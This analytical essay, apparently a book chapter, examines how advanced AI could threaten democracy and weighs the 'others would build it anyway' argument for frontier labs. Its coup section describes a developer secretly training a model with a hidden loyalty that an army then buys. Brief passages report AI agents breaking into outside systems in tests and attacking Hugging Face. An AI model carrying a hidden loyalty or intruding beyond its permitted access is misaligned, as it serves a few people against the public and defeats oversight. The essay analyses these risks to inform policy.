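A technology could end democratic government without killing many people, so a calculation based on lives or years of life would give that loss little weight. Under Bostrom's rule for people alive today, a successful superintelligence could make someone's remaining life 35 times as valuable, which would justify up to a 97% risk of death. If success also brought a permanent dictatorship that halved the quality of every year, life would still be 17.5 times as valuable, and the acceptable risk would fall only to 94%.

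A risk to democracy is hard to weigh partly because democracy has no market price. Regulators can estimate the value of a life partly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, but nobody sells the power to vote out a government. Economists could count any wars or lost growth that a dictatorship causes. That would leave out what even a prosperous person loses by living under a ruler they cannot remove.

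Democracy may also be lost gradually, with no clear date on which it ended. If a government takes over the courts one year and the newspapers a few years later, voters may have no obvious moment to resist, and an analyst may be unable to say which decision caused the loss.

Above all, the end of democracy removes the means of correcting the mistake that caused it. Survivors of a laboratory pandemic could vote out the ministers who allowed the research and elect others to ban it, but people under a secure dictatorship could not reverse the decision that led to it, or any later one. The harm therefore depends heavily on how long the dictatorship lasts. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average. If technology cut that chance to 0.1%, the average would be 1,000 years. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how dictatorship, which people have recovered from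 many times, could become an existential catastrophe.

### A coup that needs few people

People who seize power illegally usually need a lot of help. In August 1991, opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. A coup could then happen as follows:

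1. Armies and ministries replace soldiers and officials with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost or speed.
2. Someone makes the AI loyal to themselves. A head of state might do this openly, by having every military system answer to one office. A developer might do it secretly during training, so that an army buys systems with a hidden loyalty.
3. The same person or group gets exclusive use of the most powerful AI, so nobody else can match their planning or their cyberattacks.
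4. They seize power, and the people who would once have refused to take part are no longer in a position to stop them.

People plotting an AI-enabled coup might take over an existing army or build their own armed force. Elected leaders could instead use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Davidson describes this route in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and such coups could happen even in established democracies.

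A coup is harder to carry out when many people have to cooperate. Suppose it needs all of 100 officers to obey, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real officers watch what others do, so the true chance would be higher. But 100 copies of one AI model with the same instructions will tend to make the same choice, so if the model has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 100 obey is about 95%. This uniformity could also protect democracy if developers could train a model to refuse illegal orders reliably, because every copy would refuse.

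Nobody has measured the probability of such a coup. The argument concerns systems more capable than those armies use now, and plotters would still need machines that can hold buildings and streets. But better alignment alone would not remove the danger, because such a coup depends on AI that reliably obeys the wrong person, not on the uncontrollable AI that Hubinger worries about. A developer who reports progress on alignment should therefore also explain whose orders the system will follow and which orders it will refuse.

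### Losing influence without a coup

Democracy could also weaken without anyone plotting against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out policy. Historically, the need for educated workers and motivated armies gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders.

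In their account, AI weakens this dependence step by step. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs. As wages shrink, tax revenue comes increasingly from AI companies' profits, and the government has less reason to invest in its citizens' education or health. Ministries automate too, because other states are doing so and software is cheaper than civil servants. AI-equipped police become better at predicting and stopping protests. Elections continue but have less and less effect on what the state does, as politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and explain what they mean.

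Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state taxed AI companies and shared the money with everyone, citizens who lived on the payments would depend on the state, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. It would therefore have more power over them than they had over it. The payments may still be worth making, because people without wages need an income, but they would not restore the influence citizens had lost.

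The closest historical evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy, and they tend to be less responsive to everyone else. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Dependence on taxpayers may therefore matter more for creating a democracy than for keeping one.

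Pensioners are another reason for doubt, because rights evidently can protect people whom the state doesn't need. Pensioners no longer work or serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners vote in a system that still depends on millions of workers and soldiers, who would resist if a government cancelled elections. It is less clear who could protect the vote if the state needed almost nobody.

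*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The full process does require AI that can do nearly all human work, but a government could become less responsive to its citizens well before AI reaches that point. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers. A lasting fall in that share would be a sign that the process had begun, although it would not show that voters had lost influence.

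### What the persuasion experiments measured

AI might also undermine democracy by changing what voters think. This risk is easier to test than the risk of a coup, and researchers have run large experiments on it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

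The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters' conversations raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

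The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Elections work badly if voters cannot recognise false claims, so this finding may matter more for democracy than how much more persuasive the models were.

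Five to ten months later, the models' effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The participants had also agreed to conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

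Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's views normally vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation.

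The experiment is good evidence against the fear that an ordinary chatbot could quietly change its users' politics within weeks, though it does not rule out a small effect on a close election. If half the electorate used the same chatbot and it shifted their support for a policy by one percentage point, overall support would shift by half a point. But the experiment covered only one policy and did not test votes for candidates. It also pushed each person away from their own starting view, whereas a company that wanted to swing an election would have to push everyone towards the same side.

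Reaching voters is also expensive. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful to a campaign but hardly enough to overturn democratic politics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI's success in experiments has carried over outside them. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters, so researchers may soon be able to check whether it has.

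The companies that supply the models may have more influence than any one campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if every campaign had the best AI, its makers could favour one side by deciding which positions it will argue for. A widely used model's political answers can also change quickly. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports an audit of ChatGPT's answers to users in five American states with close Senate races. Before the November election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information. About a week after the election, none did, and the share of answers naming a candidate had risen from 2 in 576 to 34 in 616. Some of the change may be due to the questions, which by then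 asked whom people should have voted for. There was no sign that OpenAI was trying to help a party, but a company that wanted to could change the answers for millions of people at once.

None of these experiments tested the dangers that Davidson and Kulveit describe. A government that no longer needs soldiers or taxpayers can ignore public opinion instead of trying to change it, so weak effects on opinion are reassuring about elections but not about coups.

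### How much weight to give the loss

One approach treats the loss of democracy as a very large harm. Suppose a woman with 40 years left would give up ten of them to avoid living under a permanent dictatorship. For her, a 10% chance of dictatorship equals an expected loss of one year of life, so she should accept it for a technology that adds two healthy years. This approach makes people state how much they care, and it lets them accept very small risks for large benefits. But her answer covers only her own life, while a lasting dictatorship would also rule people not yet born. And if someone promised her 1,000 extra years, almost any figure she gave would be small by comparison.

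A constraint avoids this by forbidding the risk whatever the benefit, as HSE does for risks above its upper limit. But it cannot forbid every risk. Radio, censuses and computer databases have all been useful to dictators, and banning anything that might help one would recreate the problem of paralysis. It is more practical to forbid particular acts, such as giving an AI system a secret loyalty or putting an automated army under one person's sole command. The public would lose almost nothing from such a ban, because benefits such as new cancer drugs don't depend on these acts.

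Constraints are much less useful against gradual disempowerment. A tax office that automates its paperwork does nothing wrong, and neither does the next one. It is better to ask whether a later government could undo the decision. Suppose a ministry can save £10 billion by handing all its work to one company's AI, or £8 billion if it keeps enough trained staff to take the work back. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the company abuses its position. If it does, a ministry that kept its staff can end the arrangement and break even, while one that didn't is trapped and loses £30 billion. The expected saving is £2 billion without the staff and £6.4 billion with them. Even an ordinary calculation can favour reversibility if it includes the chance of a mistake.

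Reversibility also has democratic value. If a majority agrees to a risky technology, later voters may want to withdraw that consent. They can do so only if they can still replace the government and the new one can enforce its orders. Even then, withdrawing consent is worth little if nobody remains who can do the work the technology took over.

But keeping decisions reversible costs money. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push out companies and states that keep people in jobs AI could do more cheaply, so one ministry's caution may not last unless the rules bind its rivals too. Many reversible decisions, such as a series of AI releases, can also add up to an irreversible position.

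These approaches suit different parts of the problem. A government can forbid the few acts that would make an AI coup easy and require each large step towards automation to be reversible. It can then count the remaining risk as a cost, using a range of values for democracy instead of a single price. If a project looks worthwhile only when democracy is given a very low value, that is a good reason to reject it.

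### When safety itself concentrates power

Preventing a catastrophe could endanger democracy too. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be 8,200 people today.

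Bostrom argues that a civilisation in that position could survive only by policing people closely enough to stop nearly every attempt, and by governing the world well enough to stop states from causing a similar disaster. For example, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that report suspicious behaviour. He does not claim that such a destructive invention certainly exists, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse these powers. But if the hypothesis is true, strong protection for privacy might be incompatible with survival.

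If thousands of people could use an AI model to make a pandemic virus, it seems safer to let only a few people have it. This conflicts directly with the advice on coups, because Davidson and colleagues consider exclusive access to powerful AI one of the main causes of danger. A single, heavily guarded government project might keep the model away from terrorists but give the head of government the exclusive access needed for a coup.

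Some critics think fear is the greater danger. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms, sometimes over a threat that later fades. The magazine argues that new AI laws should be publicly debated, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It notes that Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes without an act of parliament or Congress, and that the EU's AI Act requires regular reviews but has no firm expiry date. The warning can be sound even though some people who repeat it, such as the investor Peter Thiel, have money in AI companies.

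One reply is that many safety measures require very little surveillance of the public. The most advanced models need supercomputers that cost billions of dollars, and New Humanist quotes a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others to focus scrutiny on those few systems. Inspectors could visit a handful of data centres without reading anyone's messages. Screening orders for synthetic DNA affects more people, but far fewer than making everyone wear a tag around their neck would. This reply depends on dangerous capabilities staying expensive. If a model that could design a pandemic virus ran on a home computer, enforcing a ban would require much more intrusive policing. People who fear a surveillance state therefore have a reason to support narrow controls early.

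Another reply is that a government can restrict access without giving one person control. Bengio (2023) proposes in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that an international network of laboratories should research safe and defensive AI. Several governments could then watch one another, and no single leader would own the results. Within one country, courts, the legislature and independent auditors could check who uses a restricted model and for what. But giving more people access also creates more chances for theft, so these arrangements reduce the conflict without ending it.

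A safety measure should have to pass the same comparison as the technology it restricts. Suppose a surveillance programme lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two. If it has no other effects, the programme is worthwhile only if the dictatorship would be less than half as bad as extinction. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but a minister still needs to consider both. If DNA screening would lower the risk of extinction about as much with almost no danger to democracy, Steel's preference for less burdensome remedies rules out the surveillance programme even without exact numbers.

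An automatic expiry date makes it harder for emergency powers to become permanent, but a deadlocked parliament could let a necessary protection lapse. Lawmakers could apply automatic expiry to powers over the public, such as surveillance, and instead require a regular vote on rules that bind only a few large companies. A mistake about the company rules would cost money and delay useful products, whereas surveillance powers could help a government stay in office against the voters' wishes.

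## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

A developer may admit that a technology is dangerous and that the public never agreed to the danger, and still build it because competitors would do so anyway. The driver at the drawbridge could use the same defence if a worse driver were waiting to take his passengers across.

The argument's empirical premise is that less careful people would take a company's place if it stayed out, so the public would face at least as much risk without it. Its moral premise is that it is permissible to help create a danger that would be no smaller without one's help. The argument fails if either premise is false, so a company that is right about its rivals may still be wrong to join in.

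### Does it matter who does it?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family. An older colleague offers to get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the post will go to someone without his scruples who will advance it faster. Taking the post would support his family and slow the research, so a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, would tell him to accept. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that George would lose his integrity if he treated his deepest convictions as one more factor in the calculation.

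This explains why George may refuse. It is a weaker reason to think he would be wrong to accept, because the people the weapons might kill have more at stake than George does in keeping his integrity, and they would presumably prefer that the slower chemist take the job.

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit takes one person's bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, having developed qualms, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts even when it is too small to notice. By the same reasoning, a company that adds a tenth of a percentage point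 to the risk of extinction cannot call its share negligible.

Replacement is a harder case. If another bandit would have taken the same beans, the villagers lose nothing extra when this one joins in. But the same excuse would apply in cases where it shouldn't. Suppose two companies are each about to launch a system that they know will kill everyone, and each would launch whatever the other did. Neither company's launch changes the outcome, so the moral premise would excuse both. The premise is more plausible when applied to someone who reduces the danger by taking part, as George would.

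The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on this argument when he joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He feared that Germany would get the bomb first and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its attempt, the argument no longer applied, and he left.

Germany had given up any large-scale effort in 1942, so for two years the Allies had been racing a rival that was making little effort. When they learned this, nearly everyone on the project except Rotblat carried on. He later recalled that some colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. His departure did not stop the first test, which took place less than seven months later. The project could easily replace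 one physicist, even though its original reason for racing had gone. A developer who relies on the argument should therefore say in advance what news about its rivals would make it stop.

### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Anthropic is the clearest current case, because its leaders agree that the technology could be catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. The company's middle way is a "race to the top", in which it tries to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety. Anthropic therefore hopes to improve its rivals as well as take the place of a worse developer.

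In October 2026 Amodei told a critic, Nathan Calvin, that Anthropic's strategy works far better if the company is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints the exchange, in which Amodei lists safety measures that lost Anthropic business. The company had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but delayed general release until June while it strengthened safeguards against hacking. Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise looser ones. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”*, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that both commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals drive developers forward.

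Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*). Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

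Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wrote that Anthropic preferred flexibility to tying itself to the mast. But Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew his judgement would fail when he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are moving quickly and the company seems to have the most to lose by stopping. Kaplan may still have been right that someone worse would have taken the lead if Anthropic alone had paused, but in that case the company should not have made the promise in 2023, when it already had competitors.

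After giving up on stopping alone, Anthropic asked for a way to stop alongside other developers. In June its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro called for a mechanism that would let governments and leading developers slow or pause jointly, Quartz (2026) reported. In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown or pause. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

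Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter, and the signatories are unusually senior. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought they had understated the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

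In his September essay Amodei went further and called for developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law stands in the way.
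3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk." Hubinger puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more. If two years of work halved a 10% risk, each year would cut it by 2.5 percentage points on average, more than three times the cut needed to justify a year's delay on the simplest count of lives. So if Amodei is right, the deaths that delay would cause are a weak reason to keep going at full speed, and the case for full speed depends mostly on what rivals would do.

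### The critics' charges

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accepts that the company understands the stakes. He says its staff believe they must build the technology themselves, despite the risk, because nobody else will act responsibly. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him calling entry into such a race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take.

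The industry's history supports the word "hubristic". In a 2015 email later released in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that year. In 2021, former OpenAI staff who worried about its approach to safety founded Anthropic. Both groups decided they would be more careful than the leader, and each added a strong competitor to the race.

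In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon gave no specific evidence of negligence and no remedy. The first complaint is fair. But Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities in interviews, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed what he said about their colleagues' fears. Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon, but his resignation drew public attention, which Rotblat's did not at the time. More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts.

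The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing the dangerous kind of AI with essentially no effect on projected revenue. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), he argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an AI agent that runs for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, and that most customers do not want such agents. He does not believe these agents could become superintelligent, but he expects them to do a great deal of damage anyway.

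If Newport is right, a company could sell useful AI and stay influential without joining the most dangerous part of the race, but his revenue claim is doubtful. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Investors are paying partly for agents that work for long periods on AI research. Restraint is therefore more expensive than Newport suggests, and Anthropic has a financial reason to believe that it would be futile.

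On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement that the company is "not a safe AI company." The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, as well as both supporters and opponents of faster AI development. They object that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first," according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

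Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but Amodei had answered similar charges from Calvin in October. He defended Anthropic's deals for computing power as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and its changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. He conceded that the company had handled some things badly, including a comment that "you can't do safety from second place." On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is a real, unilateral sacrifice, but a company that stops releasing models can still use them internally to build their successors, which is the activity the signatories fear most.

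### When a careful entrant makes things worse

The empirical premise is easier to test with numbers. Suppose the first company to reach superintelligence decides the outcome for everyone, and that if only the existing rivals compete, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. A more careful company considers entering. It would carry a 15% risk if it led, and it has a 30% chance of leading. But its entry puts the rivals under more pressure, so they cut corners and their risk rises to 22%. The total risk is then:

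0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 22% = 4.5% + 15.4% = 19.9%

If the rivals had stayed at 20%, the total would have been 18.5%. The two extra points of risk among rivals cancel nearly all of the benefit, because the rivals are still more likely to lead. In general, entry lowers the total only if

L × (R − C) > (1 − L) × E

where L is the entrant's chance of leading, R is the rivals' risk without it, C is the entrant's own risk, and E is the amount by which entry raises the rivals' risk. Here the left side is 1.5 points and the right side is 1.4. The next table changes one input at a time.

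| Change to the example | Total risk if the company enters |
|---|---|
| No change | 19.9% |
| The rivals' risk rises to 23% | 20.6% |
| The rivals copy the entrant's precautions, and their risk falls to 18% | 17.1% |
| The entrant's own risk is 17% | 20.5% |
| The entrant's own risk is 5% | 16.9% |
| The entrant has a 20% chance of leading | 20.6% |
| The entrant has a 50% chance of leading | 18.5% |

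Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worthwhile because it would prevent about eight million expected deaths. But nobody can estimate the probabilities involved to within a percentage point, so a company that makes this argument cannot know whether it is making the world safer or more dangerous.

The inputs also depend on one another. A company that spends more time on safety lowers its own risk but is less likely to lead. If the entrant cut its risk to 10% and its chance of leading fell to 15%, the total risk would be 20.2%, slightly higher than if it had stayed out.

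The argument depends heavily on the assumption that only the leader matters. If every company eventually launches its own system, a safe first launch does not prevent a disastrous second one. Suppose the rivals' launch carries a 22% risk of catastrophe, the entrant's carries a 15% risk, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.78 × 0.85, or about 34%. The entrant could prevent this by using its lead to block or defend against later systems, but a company able to block everyone else would have the kind of exclusive power that makes a coup easier.

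Leaving a race is also different from never entering it. If a company's entry raised the rivals' risk to 23%, entering was a mistake, because the total risk rose from 20% to 20.6%. But if the company now leaves and the rivals do not slow down, the risk becomes 23%. The harm it did by entering can therefore give it a reason to stay. Staying may be right, but the company then owes the public more than one that entered when the race was already moving that fast.

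### What the evidence suggests about Anthropic

Anthropic should be compared with whoever would lead in its absence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so some developers are probably much less careful than Anthropic. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, observes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, which makes OpenAI the most likely replacement. OpenAI ranked first in the index's risk assessment category, and agents from both companies broke into outside systems during tests. These facts suggest that the two companies differ only modestly in how careful they are. The grades measure safety practices, and nobody knows how much improving them lowers the chance of catastrophe.

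Evidence on how Anthropic affects its rivals is mixed. GovAI says safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. After Amodei committed to outside evaluators in September, Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. But the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed their bans on military uses. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Zvi asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make one. The commentator Liron Shapira argues that Anthropic's example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Anthropic's plan to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its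 IPO filing*) must also put pressure on competitors to spend more.

Kaplan's claim that competitors were "blazing ahead" has weakened since February. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI may not pause again, but Anthropic can no longer assume that OpenAI would take the lead if Anthropic held back.

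### What the argument can justify

The argument compares two dangerous situations, so it cannot show that either is acceptable. Someone exposed to a 19.9% risk can object to it even if the risk would otherwise have been 20%. If five companies each say that the other four would go ahead anyway, each may be right, but the public still faces a danger that the five could remove together.

The argument can justify work that lowers the total risk, such as safety research or defences that rivals can copy. It can also justify building the most advanced versions of the technology, but only while the company has good evidence that its presence helps. The company should publish the estimates it relies on and let outsiders check them, because everyone in a race has reason to overrate their own care and underrate their rivals'.

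A company also has a duty to support limits that bind everyone. A company that says it would slow down if others had to has no good reason to oppose a rule that makes them, unless the rule would increase the danger in some other way. The kind of rule needed depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens their position to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. If so, promises need to be backed by penalties. But Altman reportedly told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down and worried mainly that competitors would not coordinate (Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*). If every company would keep to a deal as long as the others did, inspections to verify compliance might be enough, but with so much money at stake,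 it would be unwise to rely on inspections alone.

Anthropic accepts the duty in principle. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* lists making AI safety a universal practice "backstopped by law" among the company's goals. Its conduct is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York, while Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of the Californian law than the one that passed. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model. It would also override parts of state law, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers the federal standard too weak to justify that. Anthropic replied that the draft left out some of what it wants, including ideas from Amodei's essay not yet put into legal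 language, and promised to revise the part on state law.

Until such a law exists, companies can promise to pause if named rivals also pause, with outside evaluators checking all of them. Such a promise would not give anyone the lead, because it takes effect only when the rivals stop too. A company that refuses to make one should explain what reason it has for continuing other than competition.

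## Testing appeals to progress against regulation

A company that offers to slow down if its rivals must do the same is asking for regulation, and the usual objection to regulation is that it holds back progress. That objection can be tested only if the person making it specifies the rule, what it would delay and for how long, and what would happen without the rule. For example, the claim that regulation leads to deaths is too vague to check, but someone who claims that mandatory audits would delay a particular cancer treatment by six months can be asked for evidence of that delay.

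The economist Albert Hirschman sorted objections of this kind in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a history of arguments against reform since the French Revolution. He had already examined the first of his three patterns in a lecture, as Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, called it the perverse effect. The patterns are:

- Perversity: the rule will backfire and worsen the problem it is meant to solve.
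- Futility: the rule will achieve nothing.
- Jeopardy: the rule will endanger something valuable, such as liberty or prosperity.

Claims of perversity, futility and jeopardy each need different evidence. A critic who claims perversity needs evidence that the rule would increase the harm, while futility requires evidence that the harm would stay the same, so a critic who makes both claims against one rule has to drop one. A critic who claims jeopardy can accept that the rule works, but then has to show that the loss is larger than the gain.

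According to *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), evidence sometimes supports these objections, but often they are speculation. In an essay for *The American Prospect*, Hirschman advised reformers to study them, because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. But he also described a memorandum on a plan to deduct child support from absent fathers' wages. It listed every reaction its author could imagine, from fathers taking undeclared jobs to fathers changing their names. Hirschman pointed out that being able to imagine a reaction is very little evidence of how common it will be.

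### A manifesto and a speech

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes its claim that AI can save lives "if we let it." 404 Media reported that the manifesto also says any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI would have prevented had it existed are "a form of murder." The manifesto lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas Andreessen regards as enemies.

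The charge is that rules meant to save lives would instead lead to more deaths. This is true only if the rules would cause more deaths through delay than they prevent, but the manifesto counts only the deaths from delay. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether anybody was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. The second question points to an unstated assumption that a rule aimed at dangerous systems would also hold back the ones that treat patients. To support that assumption, Andreessen would have to name treatments that depend on the regulated systems and estimate how long the rules would delay them.

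Calling preventable deaths "murder" assumes that failing to prevent a death is as bad as killing someone. Few people apply this assumption consistently. They don't call it murder when an investor backs a video game instead of a vaccine, though that choice also leaves some deaths unprevented. If the assumption were true, a developer whose hasty launch killed people would also be to blame, so it can't settle whether to develop a technology quickly or slowly.

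Vice President JD Vance made a more careful case at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation. The warning is hard to dispute because excessive regulation is harmful by definition, so using it against a particular rule requires evidence that the rule is excessive.

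Two of Vance's other claims are easier to check. He said that Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, left small firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users. He also said that restricting AI would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead, and that when a huge company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask who gains from them.

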